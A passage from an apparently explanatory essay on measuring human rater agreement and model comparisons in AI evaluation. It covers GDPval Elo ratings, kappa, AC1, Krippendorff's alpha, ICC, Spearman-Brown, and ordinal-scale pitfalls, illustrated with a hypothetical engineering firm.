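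OpenAI then changed what it reports. For its next family of models, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis. The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. OpenAI still uses the benchmark internally. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's economists compared GDPval gains with use of the models in 19 kinds of business department. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more tended to increase their use faster, with a correlation of 0.34. With only 19 departments, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

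Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* includes more recent models. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning 51.4% of comparisons. Each rating is uncertain by at least 25 points in either direction, so the order of the top three means very little. The comparisons are also blind, but Artificial Analysis does not state on the page who or what judges them, and the ratings shouldn't be read as expert opinion.

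The ratings also don't show how the models compare with professionals. The scale is fixed by setting another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, and it has no human reference point. An earlier change of version shows that the absolute level of a rating means little. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. In the second version, which OpenAI quoted in July, they were at 1600 and 1494. Both ratings had dropped by almost 300 points, though neither model had become worse. The gap between them was 121 points before the change and 106 after, which implies that Claude would win about two-thirds of their comparisons in either version.

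### How far GDPval's graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues turned each grade into a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the person's. For two graders of the same deliverable, with grades *H*₁ and *H*₂,

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Agreement between two graders counts as 1 if their grades are identical, 0.5 if one grader calls a tie and the other has a preference, and 0 if they have opposite preferences. Agreement was 70.8% when averaged over pairs of graders and then over deliverables.

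That sounds respectable until one works out what graders would achieve by guessing. If two graders each toss a coin between the model and the person, they match half the time, so their agreement is 50%. If each picks one of three grades at random, there are nine equally likely combinations:

| Combination | Number out of nine | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 3 | 1 |
| One tie, one preference | 4 | 0.5 |
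| Opposite preferences | 2 | 0 |

The average is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/9 = 5/9, or about 56%. In general, if random graders call a tie with probability *t* and otherwise pick each output equally often, their agreement is (1 + *t*²)/2, so they appear to agree more when they call ties more often.

Graders also agree more often when one side wins most of the comparisons. If a model is so weak that each grader prefers the person's work 85% of the time and never calls a tie, two graders choosing at random in those proportions would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, more than GDPval's real graders did overall. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the least capable models, although Patwardhan and colleagues also give a simpler reason, that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. With the mix of wins, ties and losses that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, random choices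 would agree about 53% of the time.

The 71% agreement between GDPval's graders was therefore only 15 to 20 points better than chance. The same correction applies to the automated grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, which the paper describes as within 5% of the agreement between people. Measured from 50%, its margin was about three-quarters of the human one. It did worse on output from OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers suspect that it is biased towards output like its own. Kappa and related statistics correct for chance agreement systematically.

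Graders will inevitably disagree sometimes when they have to weigh a clearer layout against a more careful calculation. But if every comparison had a right answer and graders made mistakes independently, 71% agreement without ties would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time, which is a good reason to use three.

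### Grading the losses again

OpenAI took a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts from the same occupations how bad the model's work was. Roughly 48% of ratings called it acceptable but not as good as the person's. About 29% called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that called it catastrophic. In the remaining 23%, the new grader disagreed with the original verdict and considered the model's work better.

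The regrading doesn't show that GPT-5 deserved a higher score, because OpenAI regraded only the losses. If the first and second graders are interchangeable, "loss, then win" must be as common as "win, then loss", so regrading every comparison would leave the win rate roughly unchanged. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so reversing 23% of those losses would turn 14% of all comparisons from losses into wins. An equal number of comparisons, about 40% of GPT-5's wins, would have to become losses.

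The calculation is rough because the second round asked a different question and didn't allow ties, but it roughly matches the 70.8% agreement between graders that OpenAI measured. If 14% of comparisons flip in each direction, two graders disagree on 28% and agree on 72%. The 23% is therefore best read as ordinary disagreement between graders, and one expert's verdict on one deliverable is weak evidence either way.

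### Comparison or Likert rating

A side-by-side choice can pick up differences that a five-point item misses. An engineer might give two sound answers a 4 each, yet notice when reading them together that one checks the bolt spacing and the other doesn't. Side-by-side choices also reduce the effect of rater severity, since a strict engineer who would score the answers 2 and 3 makes the same choice as a lenient one who would score them 4 and 5. Allowing ties brings back some of that effect, because raters differ in how large a difference they need to see before naming a winner. Someone who calls every close comparison a tie will raise both models' wins-or-ties rates.

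A side-by-side comparison doesn't measure the absolute quality of either answer. If both answers rely on a withdrawn standard, one of them still wins. Similarly, a deliverable that lost in GDPval might be perfectly usable or might be dangerous, so OpenAI had to go back to experts and ask them to rate the losing deliverables.

Presentation can also decide a comparison. Claude Opus 4.1's lead in GDPval owed much to formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it mainly to check its files for visual faults, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that human raters preferred the new model's presentations to those of GPT-5.2 68.0% of the time, and attributes this to better looks, more visual variety and better use of generated images. Customers may want to know which model makes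 better-looking slides, but appearance is a distraction when raters judge a connection design, and differences in layout are probably even harder to ignore when two documents are side by side than when they are rated separately.

Preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose four of the firm's engineers care most about correctness and rank the models A, B, C. Four care most about speed of use and rank them B, C, A, and four who want full explanations rank them C, A, B. Each engineer's ranking is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by eight votes to four. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength and wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair. A single rater's preferences can also be circular. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed this in some people choosing between options that differ in more than one respect. The firm can look for circles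 by comparing the Bradley-Terry predictions with the actual result for each pair. Average ratings can't form a circle, because they can always be put in order, but they would also hide the disagreement between the three groups of engineers.

Several studies have used both rating scales and side-by-side comparison on the same material, and most of the evidence favours comparison, at least for reliability. In the 2007 machine-translation evaluation by Callison-Burch and colleagues, two raters gave the same score on a five-point scale 40% of the time for fluency and 38% for adequacy. When raters ranked translations instead, two of them agreed 58% of the time on whether one translation in a pair was better or the two were equal. Some agreement happens by chance, and this is more likely with three options than with five. When the five-point scores were converted to "better", "worse" or "equal",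 agreement rose to between 52% and 54%, still slightly lower than for ranking.

In 2010, Anja Belz and Eric Kow ran three pairs of experiments on the fluency and clarity of computer-generated text. One experiment in each pair used a rating scale, and the other asked raters which of two texts was better and by how much. When comparing texts, raters agreed more with each other and with their own earlier judgements, and the researchers found more statistically significant differences between systems.

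Ratings and side-by-side comparisons can also lead to different verdicts. In 2023 Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover collected both for language-model answers and found that the preferences implied by the two disagreed about 60% of the time. Part of that presumably comes from ties, since people can give two answers the same rating and still prefer one side by side. The rest looks more concerning, because people tended to give denser answers higher ratings but to favour the more accurate answer when they compared two directly. If engineers behave the same way, seeing a second answer may help them catch a mistake. For example, if one answer uses a load factor of 1.35 and the other uses 1.5, they can see that the factor needs checking.

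That would be a reason for the firm to ask for comparisons as well as ratings. It should collect the correctness scores first, then ask which answer the engineer would rather hand to a graduate. Engineers who first notice an error during the comparison should be able to record it without changing the earlier score. If B wins two-thirds of the comparisons but both models average 2 out of 4 for correctness, B is the better model, but its correctness score is still a good reason not to buy it.

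## Measuring how far experts agree

Some of the 71% agreement between GDPval's graders was due to chance, and some of any agreement between the firm's engineers will be too. Researchers measure agreement with several statistics, which can give very different figures for the same ratings because they measure different things.

| Statistic | What it measures | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often two raters give the same score | A first look at any ratings |
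| Cohen's kappa | How far two raters agree beyond what their habits of answering would produce by luck | Two raters, unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | The same, but large disagreements count for more | Two raters, ordered scales |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How much smaller the disagreements are than if someone had shuffled the scores among the outputs | Any number of raters, with gaps in the data |
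| Gwet's AC1 | How far raters agree beyond what occasional guessing would produce | Categories, when one is very common |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | What share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between outputs | Numerical scores |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two engineers each judge whether 100 answers are acceptable.

| | Engineer 2 accepts | Engineer 2 rejects | Total |
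|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 accepts | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Engineer 1 rejects | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The two engineers agree on 87 of the 100 answers. Both accept 85 and both reject 2. But two people who accept nearly everything will often agree whatever they read. One engineer accepts 92% of the answers and the other accepts 91%. If they gave verdicts at random in these proportions, both would accept 0.92 × 0.91 = 83.7% of the answers and both would reject 0.08 × 0.09 = 0.7%, so they would agree 84.4% of the time.

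The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.870 − 0.844)/(1 − 0.844), or about 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The engineers' agreement exceeded chance by 2.6 percentage points, out of a possible 15.6. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If two raters choose between two labels and both favor the same one, using it 95% of the time, they should agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

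Kappa depends heavily on the mix of outputs. If both engineers had accepted the same 47 answers, rejected the same 40 and still disagreed on 13, their agreement would still have been 87%, but chance agreement would have been only about 50% and kappa would have been 0.74. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 as a remedy.

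*Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* describes a second paradox, in which kappa rises because two raters' totals differ. If Engineer 1 had accepted all 13 disputed answers and Engineer 2 had rejected them all, agreement would still be 87%, but kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.21, even though Engineer 1 would now be consistently more lenient.

### Why AC1 comes out so much higher

The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of luck. With two categories,

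chance agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the average share of answers that the two raters accept. In the example, *p* is 0.915, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.915 × 0.085 = 0.156. AC1 is then (0.870 − 0.156)/(1 − 0.156), or about 0.85.

Gwet assumed that raters guess only on some outputs, and rarely when nearly all their verdicts fall into one category. His estimate of chance agreement therefore shrinks as one category becomes more common, while Cohen's grows. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet objected that kappa's chance term can reach 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. AC1 and kappa are nearly equal when the two categories are about equally common. In the 47-and-40 example, both are 0.74.

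AC1 has a serious weakness too. Two engineers who accepted 92% and 91% of the answers at random would agree 84.4% of the time, which gives an AC1 of 0.82. A high AC1 therefore doesn't show that anyone read the answers. If the firm wants to know whether its engineers can recognise a bad answer, kappa is the better measure, because both engineers rejected only two of the 15 answers that at least one of them rejected.

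The supplement to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) describes how three of the researchers checked language models' answers to reasoning questions against reference answers. Raters A and B agreed on 84% of the 100 outputs they shared, with a kappa of 0.38 and an AC1 of 0.82. Rater C, the lead author, then rated the same outputs. Of the 16 on which A and B disagreed, C agreed with A on 14 and with B on one. Overall, A and C agreed on 97% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.90 and an AC1 of 0.96.

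Rater B seems to have accepted wrong answers. Among outputs that two automatic scorers both marked wrong, B accepted 12 of 27, A accepted 1 of 23, and C accepted none of 26. A reader who saw only the AC1 of 0.82 would have had little reason to look for this problem, but a kappa of 0.38 would have given them one. The firm should publish the two-by-two table, since readers can calculate either statistic from it.

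### Agreement on a scale

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On the firm's four-point correctness scale, that would put a 3 against a 4 on the same footing as a 1 against a 4, although only the second pair of engineers disagree about whether the design is dangerous. Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by luck)

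With quadratic weights, the most common choice, a gap of one point counts as 1, two points as 4 and three points as 9. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), two education specialists rated conversations for skills such as resolving conflict. The researchers used plain kappa to measure agreement on whether a conversation contained enough evidence to score, and quadratically weighted kappa for the scores themselves, which ran from 1 to 4. Weighted kappa is usually higher than plain kappa when most disagreements are small, so a study needs to name the version it used.

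Both kinds of kappa compare two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and doesn't require all of them to score everything:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between scores that different raters gave to the same output. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two scores when all the scores are pooled. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, for example by counting all mismatches equally or by squaring the gap between scores. For the two engineers' yes/no verdicts, alpha is 0.17, almost the same as kappa, so it doesn't avoid the kappa paradox.

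Alpha suits the firm's reading plan, in which all twelve engineers score three of the questions and only four score each of the others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a version of alpha for ordinal data with a similarly incomplete design, in which people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale.

### The intraclass correlation

For a single rater, the most common form of ICC is

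ICC(2,1) = *V*(outputs) / (*V*(outputs) + *V*(raters) + *V*(residual))

*V*(outputs) is the variance from differences between outputs, *V*(raters) is the variance from differences in how severely raters score, and *V*(residual) is the remaining variance. The "2" means the researchers treat their raters as a sample from a larger group, and the "1" means the figure applies to one rater's score.

Researchers can't observe these variances directly, so they estimate them from mean squares, a standard measure of spread. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of chatbots' answers to dental patients, gives the formula:

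ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (*R* − 1)MSE + *R*(MSR − MSE)/*n*)

For *R* raters and *n* outputs, MSB is the mean square between outputs, MSR is the mean square between raters and MSE is the residual mean square. Suppose one engineer rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague rates the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. MSB is 3.33, MSR is 2 and MSE is 0, so the ICC is 3.33/(3.33 + 2 × 2/4), or 0.77.

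The same eight scores have a percent agreement of 0% and an ordinary correlation of 1. Correlation is unaffected by differences in severity, which may partly explain why the writing experts in *RAVEL* had a correlation of 0.87 but a kappa of only 0.71. The "consistency" version of the ICC is also unaffected, and would be 1 here. It is good enough for comparing models A and B if every engineer scores both. If the firm plans to reject any answer that scores below 3, severity matters, so the firm needs the "absolute agreement" version given above.

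### Why averages look more reliable than individuals

Averaging the scores of several raters cancels some of their individual noise. If one rater's reliability is *r*, then a share *r* of the variation in that rater's scores is real and a share 1 − *r* is noise. Averaging *k* raters divides the noise by *k*, so the reliability of the average is *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*). Rearranging this gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910:

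reliability of an average of *k* raters = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the counselling study by Hallmen and André, four school counselling experts scored the same 24 practice conversations for overall helpfulness. The ICC for a single expert's score was 0.53. For the average of all four, the formula gives 4 × 0.53/(1 + 3 × 0.53), or 0.82, which matches the figure Hallmen and André report. Most of the conversations in the study had a score from only one expert, so Hallmen and André sensibly used 0.53 to estimate how well a computer could predict those scores at best.

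The Spearman-Brown formula also works well in practice. In *Better Together*, up to fifteen people rated reports against US intelligence standards, and the researchers calculated the ICC of the average rating for every possible subgroup. It was 0.498 for two raters, 0.608 for three and 0.897 for fifteen. From the two-rater figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen.

The average of several experts' ratings can be reliable even when the individual experts agree very poorly. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* gives both forms of ICC for three evaluators who scored chatbots' answers about recovery from back surgery. The last column below shows how many such evaluators would be needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80, estimated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

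| Criterion | One evaluator | Average of three | Evaluators needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.524 | 0.768 | 4 |
| Completeness | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 0.250 | 0.500 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.154 | 0.353 | 22 |

Researchers see the same effect when they compare one rater with a consensus. Chi and colleagues warn that a language model can agree more closely with the average of two experts than the experts agree with each other, and that this doesn't make the model a better judge than either expert. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share.

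### When the outputs are too much alike

Hallmen and André also report a calibration exercise from a different training programme, in which medical students advised a parent about vaccination. Four experts scored five of these conversations, and two of them scored a sixth. Alpha was only 0.24, but 94% of the paired scores were within one point of each other.

| Conversations | Same score | Within one point | Alpha |
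|---|---|---|---|
| 6 about vaccination | 42% | 94% | 0.24 |
| 24 about school | 47% | 97% | 0.52 |

The experts' scores differed by almost the same amount in both programmes, but alpha was less than half as high for the vaccination conversations. Hallmen and André attribute the low figure to restricted variance, meaning that the six conversations were too similar in quality. When nearly every conversation deserves a 3 or a 4, a one-point disagreement between experts is as large as any real difference between the conversations. Six conversations are also too few to give a stable alpha.

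The variances from earlier sections illustrate this effect. With a noise variance of 0.4, a single engineer's reliability is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, if the answers' real quality has a variance of 0.3. It falls to 0.1/0.5, or 0.20, if that variance is 0.1, and rises to 0.9/1.3, or 0.69, if it is 0.9. The engineers are equally careful in all three cases, and their scores are typically off by 0.63 points, the square root of 0.4. Statisticians call this typical error the standard error of measurement. The firm should report it next to the ICC because it doesn't depend on how much the answers vary in quality.

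Restricted range is a common problem when models are good, because most outputs get similar high scores. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports how people scored the news summaries in SummEval, a widely used dataset. On a scale of 1 to 5, 88% of the fluency scores and 89% of the factual consistency scores were 5. Two raters who assigned scores at random in these proportions would agree nearly 80% of the time.

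A wider range of answer quality raises the ICC. If the firm added a few terrible answers to its sixty, everyone would give them low scores and the ICC would rise, although the engineers would be no better at telling good answers from mediocre ones. The firm should therefore leave any planted test answers out of the calculation.

### What recent expert panels achieve

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among ten physicians, all co-authors. Each physician marked five models' answers to 200 medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. They worked independently, with written guidelines but no calibration session. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a kappa of 0.612, and alpha for the whole panel was 0.598. Kappa rose to 0.709 when the researchers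 compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine.

The physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and alpha for these ratings was only 0.208. The two alphas aren't strictly comparable because they use different measures of distance, but the gap is large. One likely reason is that the physicians could see a reference answer when they judged correctness but had no such reference when they rated difficulty. The firm's engineers won't have reference answers, so they will probably agree less on correctness than these physicians did.

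Abstentions may also inflate the physicians' agreement figures. The analysis left out any pair in which either physician abstained, which excluded many of the answers that physicians found hardest to judge. In the full set of 3,800 questions, the typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

The kappa paradox also appears within this study. Physicians agreed most often about the answers of Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave mostly wrong answers. Percent agreement for those answers was 89.1%, and kappa was 0.618. A larger version of the model had lower percent agreement, at 82.9%, but a higher kappa, at 0.656.

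In Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, five senior specialists scored reports by 16 models and 60 physicians on nine criteria. The paper calls the scoring "highly reliable" and gives ICCs from 0.748 to 0.940, but these are all ICC(2,k), which measures the reliability of the five specialists' average score. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of between about 0.37 and 0.76 for a single specialist. The averaged form suits the paper's comparisons, which use all five specialists' scores, but it is a much weaker guide to whether two specialists would agree on a particular prescription.

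Agreement was higher on the models' reports than on the physicians' for most criteria. For prescriptions, the ICC was 0.903 for models and 0.668 for physicians. Xie and colleagues describe the ratings of the models as more consistent, but the models ranged from much better than the physicians to much worse, so their reports may just have been easier to tell apart. The ratings for how to take the medicine also suggest that a wider range raised the ICC. It was about 0.64 for each group separately but 0.748 for both together, probably because several models scored more than a point higher than the physicians, which widened the range.

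| Study | Raters | What they judged | One rater | Average of panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 physicians | Correctness | Kappa 0.61 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | 5 specialists | Nine clinical criteria | ICC 0.37–0.76 (calculated) | ICC 0.75–0.94 |
| Hallmen and André | 4 counselling experts | Helpfulness | ICC 0.53 | ICC 0.82 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 3 communication experts | 21 questions about empathy | Weighted kappa 0.11–0.84 | – |

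The ranges suggest that agreement depends at least as much on the question as on the raters.

### The trouble with "substantial"

Many papers describe their agreement statistics in words. The best-known scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who published it in 1977 and admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. It labels a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

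Other researchers use different cutoffs. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of German hospital pharmacists, treats an alpha below 0.67 as poor, but labels the ICC using a more lenient scale by the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, a study of secure youth care, uses stricter labels for the ICC. A value of 0.62 could therefore be described in four different ways.

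| Scale | Usual statistic | Label for 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Substantial |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Good |
| START:AV study | ICC | Moderate |
| CLEO study | Alpha | Poor |

The physicians' judgements of correctness had a kappa of 0.612 and an alpha of 0.598, so a researcher could call their agreement "substantial" or "poor" depending on the statistic and the scale used to interpret it.

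Landis and Koch's labels are even less suitable for AC1. The agreement between the two engineers' verdicts would be "almost perfect" by AC1 and "slight" by kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the labels to AC1 for this reason, and *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* notes that AC1 has no established thresholds of its own. The labels also don't show uncertainty. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the trained annotators' kappa for endorsement was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, which runs from "slight" to "substantial".

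Kumar and colleagues also call the labels arbitrary. They judged crowdworkers and language models against the agreement that experts reached on the same question, which allows for some questions being harder than others. But if three experts barely agree, their level of agreement is a low standard for a model to meet.

How reliable the ratings need to be depends on the decision the firm is making. A modest ICC is enough to choose between two models if the firm averages the scores across thirty questions and several engineers. The same ICC would be far too low if one engineer's score decided whether a graduate could use an answer without further checks.

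### Agreement with one's own earlier ratings

None of these figures measures whether a rater would give the same output the same score again. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, existing benchmarks for generated text contain no data on this kind of consistency, though measuring it is standard in fields such as essay marking and physical therapy.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' scores stayed the same over time. Experts scored business proposals that a language model had written from patents, then scored some of them again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores compared, but there may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are exact eighths.

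In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, people rated some pairs of responses a second time after a long gap, with the order of the responses reversed. Every second rating was within one point of the first. Different people's ratings were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time, depending on the question, so some of the disagreement between raters was probably consistent rather than random.

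Comparing agreement between raters with each rater's agreement with themselves can help explain why raters disagree. In the running example, the noise variance of 0.4 covers everything that makes one engineer's score differ from another's. Part of it may be a stable personal view, which the engineer would repeat if they scored the answer again, and part may be a passing mood or a slip. Reliability between engineers is 0.3/0.7 regardless of the size of each part, but an engineer's reliability with themselves is higher when more of the variance comes from stable views.

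| Source of disagreement | Stable part | Passing part | Reliability between engineers | Reliability with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly personal views | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 |
| Mostly slips and moods | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 |

The firm could ask each engineer to rescore four of their 24 answers after a month. This would take each engineer about an hour and give 48 repeats. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* recommends the absolute-agreement form of the ICC for such repeats, because a rater who has become stricter is no longer consistent. Engineers who remember their first scores will look more consistent than they are, so a longer gap is better.

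Language models acting as judges are much easier to test because they can score the same text again in seconds. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each on identical requests. When choosing the better of two conversations, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

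### Is disagreement noise or opinion?

Many researchers treat disagreement as a fault to remove. Globerson and colleagues had experts try out their scoring guide on sample conversations, then revised it wherever agreement was low or the experts found the wording ambiguous. This approach is easiest to justify when the question has a right answer. For example, if one engineer accepts a load factor that the current standard forbids, it isn't useful to record the disagreement as a difference of opinion.

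Lin and colleagues argue that experts who disagree may be applying different but reasonable standards. Their nine experts judged qualities such as innovativeness and market size, which depend on priorities as well as facts. When the researchers tried to make a language model imitate each expert, adding the expert's own written criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that some professional judgement is hard to put into words. If so, a more detailed scoring guide would not make all experts agree. But the model had only eight billion parameters, and a stronger one might have used the criteria better.

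Their own repeat scores also weaken the argument. If most of an expert's scores change within three months, some of the disagreement between experts must come from unstable scoring rather than professional conviction. Even a stable disagreement may not be legitimate, since an engineer who relies on a withdrawn standard will make the same mistake every time.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement often comes from the question. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had classified texts. Alpha between the human coders averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven, and language models also agreed less with people in the lower-agreement studies. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that the questions on which experts disagreed with each other tended to be those on which they disagreed with a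 language model. Vague concepts, or texts with too little information to decide, would explain why people and models struggle with the same questions, while careless raters would not.

Reviewing disagreements one by one can separate their causes. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that its author and a language-model judge labelled thirty parts of models' answers and disagreed on twelve, giving a kappa of 0.45. On review, the author attributed five disagreements to their own mistakes and three to the judge's, and found four "genuinely borderline". The split is rough because the author was marking their own work, but it shows that a single kappa can combine mistakes with differences that more care would not remove.

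The firm could do the same whenever two engineers' scores for an answer differ by two points or more. A third engineer, who doesn't know who gave which score, would read both explanations. The firm could then correct slips, reword the question if the engineers understood it differently, and leave real differences of opinion as they are. It should keep the original scores, because agreement calculated from the corrected ones would overstate how far the engineers agreed on their own.

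*From annotation to reasoning* (2026), which discusses how experts should judge models' interpretations of culture, recommends keeping every expert's assessment and explanation, and separating an expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Suppose two engineers at a firm estimate the chance that a design is safe. If both say 50%, the firm needs more information about the design. If one says 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the firm needs to find out what one of them knows that the other doesn't.

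The engineers will probably still disagree about usefulness after they have corrected every slip. If six give an answer 4 because it gets a graduate started quickly, and six give it 2 because it explains too little, the average of 3 matches neither group's rating. The firm should report both groups' ratings and reasons, since a team that trains graduates may want a different model from a team working to a deadline.

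## Deciding whether a difference between models is real

Suppose model B averages 3.1 out of 4 for correctness and model A averages 2.8. Other questions or other engineers would have given slightly different averages, so the firm needs to know whether B's lead of 0.3 could be luck. The usual tool is the t-test. It divides the lead by its standard error, which is how much the lead would typically vary if someone repeated the study, and converts the result into a p-value. The p-value is the probability of seeing a lead at least this large, in either direction, if the models were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

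Many researchers skip this step. Garces Arias and colleagues found that the share of text-generation papers using any statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

A t-test on raw ratings assumes that the steps of the scale are equally large and that each rating is independent evidence. Counting related ratings as independent is probably the more serious problem, although unequal steps have been debated more.

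### When the steps are unequal

On the firm's correctness scale, a 1 means an answer could lead to an unsafe design, and a 3 means it needs a small correction. Suppose 90% of model A's answers score 4 and 10% score 1, while 60% of model B's score 4 and 40% score 3. Model A averages 3.7 and model B averages 3.6. But if the firm thinks an unsafe answer is bad enough to count as −5 instead of 1, A's average drops to 3.1, below B's.

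The firm can find out whether its result depends on the spacing by comparing how many answers reach each level.

| Level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 90% | 100% |
| 3 or higher | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

B is ahead on the first two rows and A on the last, so which model wins depends on the spacing. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) prove in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* that a difference keeps its direction under every spacing only if it has the same direction at every level. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* checking this before comparing averages, and point out that rank-based tests can mislead in the same way.

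Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that treating the steps between scores as equal can produce false alarms, missed differences and even reversed results. In their survey of three psychology journals, every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the steps as equal. Their explanation assumes that raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and give the next score up when perceived quality passes a threshold.

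In the invented example below, engineers rate usefulness from 1 to 4, with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Model A's answers vary little in usefulness (a standard deviation of 0.5), while model B's vary widely (a standard deviation of 2).

| Error | A's real average | B's real average | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.79 | 3.22 |
| Missed difference | 3.23 | 3.90 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
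| Reversed result | 3.60 | 3.90 | 3.57 | 3.22 |

Many of B's answers are far more useful than a 4 requires, but 4 is the highest score engineers can give. The average score therefore understates B's successes but not its failures. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several rating questions doesn't solve the problem.

Whether this is an error depends on the criterion. Two answers that both deserve a 4 for usefulness can still differ greatly in how useful they are, but an answer without errors is already as correct as it can be. About 12% of B's answers in the example would score 1, so if the scores were for correctness, the firm would be right to prefer A, whatever the underlying averages.

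### The case for averages

Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated. In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, Norman defended using t-tests and similar methods on ratings. According to *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, his real and simulated data showed that these methods are generally more robust than the rank-based alternatives.

In newer experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people use wellbeing scales only slightly unevenly. They also reanalysed more than 80 economics papers and calculated how uneven the steps between ratings would have to be to reverse each result. A plausible amount of unevenness could reverse about 20% of the results, and about 60% could be reversed if any spacing was allowed. Of the results with p-values below 0.001, about 94% stayed significant at the 0.05 level under any spacing, but results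 with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were fragile. Engineers may use a correctness scale less evenly than the public uses a wellbeing scale, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

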